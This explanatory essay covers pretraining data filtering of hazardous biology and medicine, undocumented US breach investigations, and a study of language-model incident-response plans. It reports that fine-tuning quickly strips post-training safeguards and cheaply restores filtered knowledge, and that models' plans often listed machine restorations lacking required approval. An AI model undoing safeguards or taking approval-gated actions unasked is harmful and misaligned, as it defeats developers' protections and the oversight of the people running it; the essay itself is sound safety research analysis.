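WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions, covers facts that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. A serious flaw is that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together. Random guessing gets 25% on either version.

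| Filter | Hazardous subject, options shown | Hazardous subject, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

General ability barely changed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology and virology, by 1.7 points. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

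With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. This is supported by another of their experiments, in which they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the subject to make the ignorance more durable, and scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the models had probably become better at recognising plausible answers. Some of the remaining score could still come from real inference from general biology, and the experiment cannot separate that from test-taking tricks.

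### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models hazardous biology by fine-tuning them on 24,453 research papers. Two passes through the papers took up to 10,000 steps (rounds of parameter adjustment) and about 300 million tokens, but the models' knowledge of the subject stayed low. Safeguards that other researchers had added after pretraining usually failed within several hundred steps. In this study, even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid the post-training safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

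How durable the filtering is depends on whether one considers only the cost of computing or also the difficulty of obtaining suitable text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 10,000 training steps as roughly enough to recover the lost performance, and estimate that such a run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, but they expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP question sets and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000. Similarly, a developer could train on a company's private playbooks cheaply but would first have to obtain them.

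Supplying the information in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. This supports using retrieval to fill in missing facts. However, the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand, so the test mainly measured reading comprehension. Following a playbook during an incident also requires deciding which of its steps apply.

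### Filtering single words

Deleting a whole document to remove a few sentences wastes text, but leaving those sentences in may be enough to teach the subject. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related parts of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could see these tokens but was not trained to predict them, and in the other, a blank marker replaced them.

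A model of 1.8 billion parameters trained with the blank marker predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model trained with whole medical documents removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to the level of guessing. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and left scores in other subjects unchanged.

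The token-filtered models also answered everyday health questions badly. Correct answers fell tenfold according to the paper's text, and up to twentyfold according to a chart caption. Some answers were obvious nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Others were coherent but false, which is more dangerous because a reader without medical training might believe them.

### The effect of model size

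So far, the gap left by withholding text from training has grown with model size. Rathi and Radford found this in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found it in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, trained without a set of specialist texts that included research papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that a small model's progress in any subject is mostly progress in general language, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its further progress has to come from specialist text.

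Roland and colleagues' design may also be closer to organisational secrecy. They held back collections of specialist papers but apparently did not remove every mention of those subjects from the general web text. If so, the models could still learn about cybersecurity from ordinary pages, but this did not make up for the missing papers. However, the experiment measured how well the models predicted similar papers, which gives little indication of how they would handle an actual intrusion.

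Maiwald and colleagues tested the idea outside human language. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and can estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in their training data. For viral proteins, predictions of mutation effects improved only 36% as much from the smallest model to the largest with filtering as without it. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

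The protein models did not readily generalize from one group of viruses to another. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families. Fine-tuning on permitted data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, recovered part of the lost performance. It closed 63% of the largest filtered model's original gap in predicting viral mutations, but it also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead.

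Fine-tuning on the removed viral sequences restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The sequences are mostly public, so an attacker could easily find them. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* also warns that filtered knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological models.

### Whether a model can work out what is missing

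Together, these results suggest that a capable model will not reconstruct a withheld subject from everything else it has learned. Some filtered models learned biology but not the hazardous part of it, others learned general science but not medicine, and increasing their size did not help. But the largest models tested had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses or from a few examples in its prompt.

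The result is harder to apply to professional writing because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on their subject, while a hospital that keeps its incident reports private leaves medical textbooks, published safety standards and public inquiry reports in place. The amount of text removed is a poor predictor of how much a model fails to learn. The study of the data compliance gap found little change after removing about 8% of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues removed a similar share of documents but chose them for a single subject, and their models failed to learn most of what they otherwise would have about it. Organisational secrecy probably falls between these two cases, because it can remove almost every account of how a particular kind of team works while leaving plenty of text about the field.

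Earlier research found that filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. The order of steps in a playbook is a precise fact. The habit of stopping to ask a colleague is closer to a tendency, so a model might acquire it from other text, or lack it for reasons unrelated to the missing playbooks. Developers have also tried adding text about good conduct, but that is a different intervention and needs its own evidence.

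### Withholding as a safeguard

O'Brien and colleagues intend their models to be ignorant of hazardous biology. They are mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model or monitor its use, and users can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary from the research group that trained the models, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where the developer controls and monitors access. Knowledge that a model never acquired is much harder to extract. The filtering adds less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

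O'Brien and colleagues do not consider filtering sufficient, since an attacker can put the missing information into the prompt. They recommend combining it with other safeguards, although none of the combinations they tested withstood fine-tuning and prompting together. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) later made relearning harder by training a model against medical text during pretraining, as well as filtering it out. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

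The main objection to filtering is that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Virology can help someone design a pathogen or develop a vaccine, and knowledge of software flaws helps people exploit or patch them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. The paper adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people could misuse alignment methods, warns that a censor could use the same filters, and that filtering a public data collection could affect other developers' models without their knowledge.

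Defenders would lose less if trusted users had more access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting these users connect a filtered model to a restricted database. Their results with abstracts in the prompt make this plausible. Roland and colleagues instead store knowledge of each hazardous subject in a removable part of the model, which a developer could switch on for a vetted laboratory and delete for everyone else. Anthropic, which collaborated on this work, has not used the method in any of its production models. Both proposals require someone to decide who counts as a defender, and a small company's security team might have trouble qualifying.

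A model that lacks hazardous knowledge may also be worse at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse hazardous biology questions, and it also refused 97 of 166 questions on general virology. They trained another version on the hazardous answers too, tied to a special marker that is absent in normal use, and it refused only 33 of the general questions. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (correlation 0.54). The study varied what the models learned in fine-tuning, so it is only indirect evidence about filtering pretraining data.

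Rathi and Radford's results seem to point the other way, but their refusal test required only a broad distinction between medical and general requests. After being trained to refuse medical questions, models whose training data had medical tokens removed refused about twice as many of these questions as an unfiltered model did, without refusing general requests more often. Separating medicine from everything else is easy for a model that has barely encountered medicine, because all of it is unfamiliar. The filtered models were much worse at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Lee and colleagues' test required a similarly fine distinction within one field, as does deciding which of two similar security alerts is the serious one.

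## Breach investigations that are never written up

Telling a serious security alert from a harmless one takes knowledge of how earlier incidents turned out. Much of that knowledge comes from investigations after breaches, when specialists examine the victim's computers, work out how the attackers got in and advise on how to keep them out. In the United States, these specialists often don't write down what they learn. To find out why, Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 28 lawyers, 20 investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others between 2020 and 2022 for *Lessons Lost* (2023). A companion article on the law, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), draws on the same 69 interviews. Neither study examined AI, so any conclusion about language models drawn from them is an inference.

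### From the insurer's hotline to the lawyer

At least four million US firms had cyber insurance by 2020. When one of them detects an intrusion, its insurer asks it to call an emergency hotline, which a law firm typically runs. The lawyer recommends investigators from a list of firms whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay, and often hires them on the victim's behalf. The lawyer then usually joins the regular progress calls and strongly influences what the investigators examine.

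A few law firms dominate this work. Woods and colleagues found that four firms hold 38% of the relationships with insurers, and one works with 80% of the insurers in the sample. Investigators who displease such a firm risk losing a steady supply of cases. One said investigators are generally a lot more afraid of the lawyers than of the client.

Lawyers hold this position largely because they can keep information confidential. In the US, people who sue a company can demand relevant documents from it through discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with consultants the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Either rule may cover an investigator's report if its purpose is legal, but a report that also helps the company repair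 its network may not qualify.

Courts have differed over which breach investigations are privileged, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) describe in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* After hackers stole 41 million payment card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013, the company ran two investigations, and a court ruled that the one done only for its lawyers was privileged. The security firm Mandiant was already working for the health insurer Premera when it discovered a breach during an audit. Premera changed the contract so that Mandiant reported to outside lawyers, but the court refused to treat the resulting report as privileged. In 2021, the hotel chain Marriott won privilege for a report by IBM, its existing security contractor, after signing a new contract that included its law firm.

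In the ruling that lawyers mentioned most, a court decided in 2020 that the bank Capital One had to hand over its investigators' report. Several lawyers concluded that the only safe choice was not to have a report written.

### How often anyone writes a report

Nobody has counted the missing reports, and the most striking figures in the two studies are individual interviewees' estimates of their own work. One investigator said that lawyers request a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". One lawyer obtained written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% of the time afterwards. One of the largest US cyber insurers sees a forensic report in less than 5% of claims, though reports may exist for some of the others.

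The wider interviews suggest that these people are not outliers. Of the 23 lawyers asked about their advice to clients, about half said they normally tell investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. The researchers spoke to people at 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms with more than two relationships with insurers. That is good coverage of the insured US market, but people who agree to an interview may differ from those who decline. Schwarcz and colleagues say that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is. The little evidence from other countries suggests that lawyers are less central there.

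Lawyers were more willing to request a written report when the victim had strong security, or when the attackers took no personal information and a lawsuit was unlikely. One explained that some findings are too damaging to put on paper. There are exceptions, since regulated companies may want a report to show the authorities, and payment card rules require an approved investigator whose findings go to the card industry. Still, a complete archive of private reports would probably make defenders look more competent than they are. News coverage tends to have the opposite effect because it favours disasters.

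Opening every website to AI crawlers would not recover these reports, because most were never written and companies keep the rest private. Licensing the private reports would also be difficult, because a company can lose attorney-client privilege by disclosing a document to an outsider. A breached company that licensed its reports to an AI developer might therefore give future plaintiffs access to them.

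### Softened causes and spoken advice

When investigators do write a report, lawyers usually help shape it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether the report could say a particular server was vulnerable. Some lawyers edit the draft line by line on a video call, and others write their own memo summarising the findings. Investigators also learn to censor themselves earlier in the process. One said that if a client's password was "passw0rd", an investigator should never comment on it, especially in writing.

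Recommendations are especially sensitive because if investigators list nine improvements and the client makes only three, a later victim can cite the other six as proof of negligence. Most lawyers therefore prefer investigators to give their advice aloud or on slides. This works badly for complicated repairs. One investigator pointed out that he could not read 7,000 network addresses to a client over the phone. When employees leave, the company has no record of what anyone advised. Even during the investigation, lawyers often restrict the discussion to a small group of decision-makers, so technical staff may answer a question and then have to leave the call.

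Most of the lawyers doubted that clients were less likely to follow spoken advice than written advice, but a sizeable minority thought they were. Investigators were more worried. They said IT departments use written findings to get funding for improvements, and that an attack is hard to reconstruct months later without a record. Woods and colleagues did not measure whether companies that skip the report suffer more breaches. They doubted that interviewees could judge this reliably, since few people want to blame their own profession.

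An edited breach report might describe the attackers' steps accurately but leave out the decision that let them in and the change that would have stopped them. A language model trained on thousands of such reports could become good at describing attacks without learning much about how a competent team avoids the next one.

### What the public can read

Security companies publish a large share of the available accounts. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) describes their write-ups as the source of most public identifications of attackers and most disclosures of the technical traces they leave. Government agencies also publish advisories about particular threats. Court filings occasionally reveal how a company handled a breach, but few incidents lead to a lawsuit, and many lawsuits settle before discovery.

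Some practitioners have written full accounts of their own cases. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) names Stoll (1988) and Cheswick (1992) as two of the earliest, and finds that many modern descriptions of incident response match the reasoning in them. A model can therefore learn from public text how an investigation generally proceeds, but public examples of investigators' day-to-day reasoning are much scarcer.

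Companies also publish post-mortems voluntarily, and these can be very informative. After its email service failed around the world in November 2026, Microsoft traced the outage to a defect in a July fix, a surge in traffic and nearly 14% of its capacity being unavailable for an unrelated reason. It also said its tests had missed the defect because they concentrated on weaker hardware (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). A breach lawyer might have removed that detail. But the outage was an accident that nobody could hide, and Microsoft chose what to include.

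### Measuring the bias of the public record

Security companies have commercial reasons for choosing which attacks to write about. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, argue that the companies' free reports work largely as advertising for paid reports and protection services. An impressive analysis of an attack on a famous target shows off the company's skill. An analyst at one such company told them that an attack needs something unique, such as a previously unknown software flaw, to make it into a public report. Victims who could become customers also get more attention than those with no money.

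A study examined 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports, or 13%, discussed threats to civil society, which includes activists and charities. Such threats were the main subject of just 22, or 3.5%, according to iGuRu (2020), a technology news site. By contrast, most of the independent centres' reports focused on civil society.

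The comparison shows that the two groups select differently, but it can't show the true share of attacks on civil society, because no complete list of attacks exists. Without one, nobody can use the selection formula to correct the record. The independent centres also have their own focus. One of them, Citizen Lab, which Deibert directs, specialises in digital threats to civil society. In an interview with the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, Maschmeyer advised companies to treat public reports as a rich source that omits "a significant chunk" of the activity that may threaten them.

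The study measured bias in the choice of victims, but bias towards unusual methods may matter more for judgement. If analysts mainly write up attacks that use something new, a model trained on their reports could expect an ingenious intruder where an experienced responder would first check for a stolen password. Nobody has tested whether models do this.

In *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) used freedom of information requests to count the incidents that operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, must report by law. They found 30 cybersecurity incidents for 2024, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 significant ones in its 2024 reporting year. The two counts cover different periods, and the centre also helps organisations outside the reporting rules, so the difference of 59 is not the number of incidents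 that operators unlawfully failed to report.

They also found that 36% of the attacks in the 2024 advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) concerned espionage. Which attacks appear most common depends on how incidents are collected. In English healthcare, all five cyberattacks that met the UK's reporting threshold involved ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Five cases are too few to generalise from, and the threshold favours ransomware because it requires serious disruption to a service, which a spy tries to avoid causing.

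Even basic facts vary with the source. Ali and Hicks compare several industry and government reports on how attackers first get in. Verizon's report lists the abuse of login credentials first, at 22% of breaches, followed by software flaws at 20%. Mandiant, using its own consulting cases, attributes 34% to software flaws and 16% to stolen credentials, and it did not know the cause in a third of its cases. A CISA report based on 121 assessments of critical infrastructure attributes 54% to valid accounts. The categories and years differ somewhat, but a model trained on all of these figures would have no obvious way to decide which one applies to the company it is asked about.

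The same paper cites an estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public, with a bias by revenue, industry and type of incident. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that prominent organisations receive more coverage, so a system built on such data could forecast more reliably for them than for obscure ones. The paper lists this as a limitation but does not measure it.

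### The case for confidentiality

Lawyers have better reasons to be cautious about written reports than a wish to hide mistakes. Early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive learned that attackers had compromised the IT director's computer and immediately concluded that they had got in through it, but timestamps later showed that the intrusion had begun earlier. A written record of the first theory could have misled a court. Investigators also sometimes exaggerate, and some of their recommendations are standard lists that also serve as sales pitches.

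Another reason is that people assess their own security more honestly if they do not expect an opponent to read the assessment aloud in court. Many lawyers thought this risk was small for routine audits before a breach, which companies need anyway, but litigation is a more immediate threat once an attack has succeeded.

Publication can also help attackers, who are likely to read what their targets publish. This is a strong reason to keep a current network layout secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a two-year-old account of how a team decided that an alert was harmless. Companies often have business reasons for silence too. In *A Structured Analysis of Information Security Incidents in the Maritime Sector* (2021), a small interview study, shipping and port businesses mainly feared damage to their image and finances. One interviewee suggested anonymous reporting to avoid this damage.

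Schwarcz and colleagues accept that litigation is a real risk but think lawyers give it too much weight. Most incidents never reach court, and when they do, judges often reject the claim of privilege that the precautions were meant to support. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that law firms with a steady flow of insurance cases may stress confidentiality partly because it keeps them in charge. The interviews cannot prove this interpretation of the firms' incentives.

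### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposal is for insurers to ask for written findings in small cases that are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, so that they could learn which precautions work. Some have started moving toward this, and one underwriter described a draft policy that would require customers to hand over every investigator's report. These reports would remain private, so a model could use them only if an insurer trained it on them or supplied them through retrieval.

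Earlier reformers proposed a general privilege for cybersecurity work, like the one for conversations with a doctor. Schwarcz and colleagues consider this too broad, because it would also hide routine audits that show whether a company took reasonable care. They also consider it too narrow, because a company would usually lose the protection by sharing a report with its insurer or business partners. They would instead protect only the response to an incident, whether or not a lawyer directs it, and require the company to publish standardised facts about the breach. Investigators could then write frankly, and customers who wanted to sue would still have evidence.

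The proposed privilege would lead to more written reports but keep them confidential, and so out of training data. The disclosure rule would produce public text, but a standard form with facts about a breach is unlikely to explain why the team waited an hour before disconnecting a server. Publicly funded investigations, which the researchers also suggest, look more promising for that kind of detail. They would resemble those the US National Transportation Safety Board carries out after transport accidents.

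### Reporting laws and an empty review board

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but the Act's main duties depend on a rule that CISA has yet to finalise. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

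The rule would require companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026) gives an estimate of 316,244 affected organisations under the proposed version. According to Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026), businesses objected that the rule would gather sensitive information from victims and flood the agency with reports of low-impact incidents. The public record lacks accounts of such minor incidents, although the concern about volume is understandable from an administrator's point of view.

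Little of this material would reach the public. A company that reports under the 2022 law keeps its legal privileges, and CISA can already shield voluntary reports from disclosure. A 2015 law protects companies that share technical signs of an attack and defensive measures with the government, but this information is far less than a full account of an investigation. Trade associations for infrastructure companies want Congress to extend the 2015 law for another ten years, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

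The European Union requires more. Its NIS2 directive, as adopted in 2022, requires organisations in important sectors to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must cover the likely root cause, which American lawyers try hardest to keep out of writing. A separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, sets reporting duties for finance. But the reports go to the authorities, and the public can get very little detail. An EU-wide summary from August 2025, covering incidents under the earlier rules, attributed 51% to system failures and 37% to malicious actions, but Ali and Hicks note that it gave no detail on types of attack or how the attackers got in.

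A duty to report an incident does not guarantee that anyone writes a useful account of it. When Ali and Hicks asked how attackers had entered English healthcare systems, the health department had no data. The drinking water regulator for England and Wales refused to give even broad categories of attack, citing national security.

For a few years, the United States had a body that wrote such accounts, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It first met in 2022 and brought together officials and outside experts to study major incidents and publish what they learned. The last of its three completed reviews, in April 2024, blamed a Chinese-linked intrusion into US officials' email on a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. In most private reports, lawyers would cut or soften a sentence like that.

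The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) had no power to demand evidence, and it never reviewed an accidental outage. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against US telecommunications networks. Hanson reports that the seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all had outages within six days. Each organisation gave its own explanation. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) calls such explanations self-serving, though perhaps accurate, and argues for an independent investigation.

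Two bills would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, would set up an independent board that could compel evidence and whose remit would include AI-driven attacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan House bill followed in November and would place a similar board inside CISA (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Both went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

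## Response plans by models and by analysts in a security operations centre

A breach usually reaches a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them, before it reaches lawyers and outside investigators. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, a research survey by Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), describes how these teams usually divide the work. Junior analysts sort incoming alerts and discard false alarms, more experienced analysts investigate the rest, and the most experienced look for hidden intruders. A centre's case files therefore cover the routine incidents that public accounts leave out.

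*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) used 200 such files from one centre in the financial sector to compare the plans of two language models with what the analysts had recorded doing. Depending on the model and the prompt, between 36% and 87% of the models' plans contained an action that lacked the required approval, while none of the analysts' did. The details of the study support a much weaker conclusion than that the models misjudge risk.

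### Two hundred incidents and five actions

The researchers chose closed cases of many kinds, so the sample does not show how common each kind is. It has 76 cases of malware and 73 of suspicious activity. The rest include login problems and attempts to exploit software flaws.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both companies have since released stronger models. Each model acted as an assistant that drafts a plan for an analyst to review and carries out nothing itself. It received the incident details, a sample of the recorded evidence, and a list of five permitted actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine from the network, resetting administrator credentials, blocking an outside address, and restoring a machine. The list marked isolation and restoration as needing approval. The model had to answer with only a list of actions. Each model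 planned a response to every incident twice, once with the policy rules in the prompt and once without them, for a total of 800 plans.

For comparison, a program used keyword matching to convert the tasks that analysts had logged into the same five actions. A second program then checked every plan against four fixed rules. The plans broke only the two rules against restoring or isolating a machine without approval.

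| Plans (200 in each row) | Unapproved restorations | Unapproved isolations | Plans with a violation | Share of the analysts' actions included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no policy text | 65 | 8 | 36% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, policy text | 173 | 9 | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, no policy text | 104 | 9 | 54% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, policy text | 89 | 9 | 47% | 74% |
| Analysts | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

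Restoring machines accounts for 431 of the 466 violations. Of the steps the analysts took, the one the models left out most often was resetting administrator credentials (515 times). These are totals over 800 plans, so one reset by an analyst can be counted up to four times.

### How much of the gap is judgement

The researchers could hardly have detected analysts breaking the approval rules, because they had no access to the centre's approval logs. They inferred approval from the rules for converting logged tasks into actions, so they counted an analyst who isolated a machine as having had permission.

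The models seem to have benefited from the same inference. They proposed isolating a machine about 756 times (calculated from the published totals). The checker counted only 35 of these as violations, exactly the number made in incidents where the analysts had not isolated anything. Restoration never appears in the analysts' converted record, so there was no approval to infer, and every proposal to restore a machine counted as a violation. In practice, a violation meant that a model had listed a sensitive action that the analysts had not logged.

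The analysts may have logged no restorations because another team restores machines, or because the work happens after the security case closes. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that the public data omit private context that could make an action acceptable. The answer format also gave models no way to write "ask the manager whether we can restore this machine", so a plan to ask first would have produced the same answer as a plan to restore the machine without asking.

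A more informative rule that no plan broke forbids restoring a machine before collecting evidence, because restoration can destroy traces of the attack. Models proposed restoring a machine in 431 cases, and every time they put evidence collection first, as a careful responder would.

The analysts' record is oddly uniform, so the 515 missing credential resets may not reflect a gap in the models' knowledge. The published totals match a record in which the analysts collected evidence, isolated a machine and reset administrator credentials in 191 incidents, and only collected evidence in the other nine. Such varied incidents are unlikely to have all needed the same three steps. The centre may have a standard checklist, or the conversion of all 1,147 logged tasks into three actions may have grouped together tasks that were too different. Two-thirds of the tasks became evidence collection.

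If the centre had a checklist, the models lacked a local routine that nobody outside the centre could have read about. That would be an effect of withheld writing, but the models would be missing a procedure rather than working from a skewed prior.

Isolation allows a fairer comparison because the analysts and the models both chose it often. The analysts isolated a machine in 95.5% of incidents and the models proposed it in 94.5% of plans, so the models did not propose this drastic step more often overall. However, for the nine incidents that the analysts handled without isolation, the models still proposed it in 35 of 36 plans. We would expect this if the models had learned the usual response but not what made those nine incidents different. Nine incidents are too few to establish this, and the analysts may have been wrong about some of them.

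SOCpilot therefore provides little evidence that the models have a skewed prior. A better test would let a model request approval, postpone an action or do nothing. Experienced analysts from several centres would then judge the plans without knowing who wrote them.

### Adding the policy to the prompt

Putting the rules in the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's violations by only seven percentage points, and its plans also included fewer of the steps that the analysts had taken. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same text more than doubled the share of plans with a violation. If the models had broken the rules because they had never read them, the text should have helped both. Three further runs of the whole experiment gave almost the same overall figures, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the results.

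Nearly all of Claude's increase came from restoring machines, which appeared in 173 plans, up from 65, while unapproved isolations rose from eight to nine. Barbieri and colleagues did not establish why, and nobody has tested the possible explanations. Rules that mention restoration may have drawn the model's attention to it. A rule that evidence must come before restoration can also be read as an instruction to do both. And because an analyst would review the plan, the model may have listed actions as a way of asking permission.

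Missing text cannot be the whole problem, because the models were given the relevant text. A simple checking program was more dependable, though it can only enforce rules that somebody has written down. When it deleted the 466 unapproved actions, it never removed a step that the analysts had also taken. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the program held these actions for an analyst's approval, which is closer to how a real centre would want to use it.

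### What practitioners report

SOCpilot covers one centre and a very narrow set of choices. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and specialists who test defences by attacking them. Most worked in Western Europe. All had used language models, so the group probably has a higher share of enthusiasts than the profession as a whole.

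The interviewees valued the models for writing reports and summarising news about threats. They generally thought using them to analyse incidents was not yet feasible. An analyst who had tried using a model to sort alerts found it "too generic to effectively address the unique systems of our customers." An engineer who had used one to write detection rules said it mixed up different security products.

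One manager's model kept flagging the organisation's scheduled nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. The model may have a skewed prior, because articles about data theft describe such transfers and hardly anyone publishes an article about a successful backup. It may also have lacked information about the organisation, as a new employee would. Giving the model the backup schedule could separate the two explanations. If it still flagged the backups, the missing schedule would not be the reason. Even without the schedule, an experienced newcomer would probably guess that a regular night-time transfer was a backup and check. The interview does not show what information the model had.

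Participants noticed that models tended to flag messages as phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal information or gain access) when they contained broken English or foreign-language patterns. Many well-known phishing messages are badly written, but so are many honest ones. The models seem to give poor English too much weight, though the interviews include no error rates and cannot show that training text caused this.

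Most participants were not very worried about bias in training data, and one thought that a technical system could not be biased unless someone built the bias in. However, an engineer worried that a model might favour frequent threats over rare, sophisticated ones when ranking alerts. A model trained on a public record full of unusual attacks would probably make the opposite error.

About half of the participants blamed unreliable answers on a lack of context, and many thought their own centres were more at fault than the models. Customers often own several security products that do not work together, and some have never switched on everything they bought. A model connected to only some of these products will miss things however well it was trained.

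Thurner and colleagues warn that the participants, though experts in security, may be wrong about why a model fails. Several admitted that they did not understand how the models work. The participants could see that a model lacked information about their network, but had no way of knowing what its developer had left out of the training data. Their opinions are therefore good evidence only that local context matters.

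A majority also wanted models to lean towards false alarms, because missing an attack costs far more than checking a harmless alert. This might seem to make an alarmist model desirable. But how likely an attack is and when to investigate are separate questions. If checking an alert costs *c* and missing an attack costs *L*, then checking is worthwhile whenever

probability of an attack > *c* / *L*

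If a missed attack costs 1,000 times as much as a check, an analyst should check any alert with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being real. A model that estimates these chances accurately can follow this rule and still put the most dangerous alerts first. If a model instead classifies every large transfer as theft, it can't do both, and the analysts who check its alerts will eventually stop paying attention to them.

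### Fine-tuning a small model on incidents

None of the people interviewed had fine-tuned a model for their centre, and some said they lacked the data or the expertise. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, on 68,000 examples of incidents paired with suitable responses.

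They combined this with two other methods, retrieval and planning. Retrieval looked up technical details from the logs, such as the identifier of a software flaw, in an outside source of threat information. In planning, the model generated three possible actions, simulated what would follow each one, and chose the one that seemed to lead to the quickest recovery.

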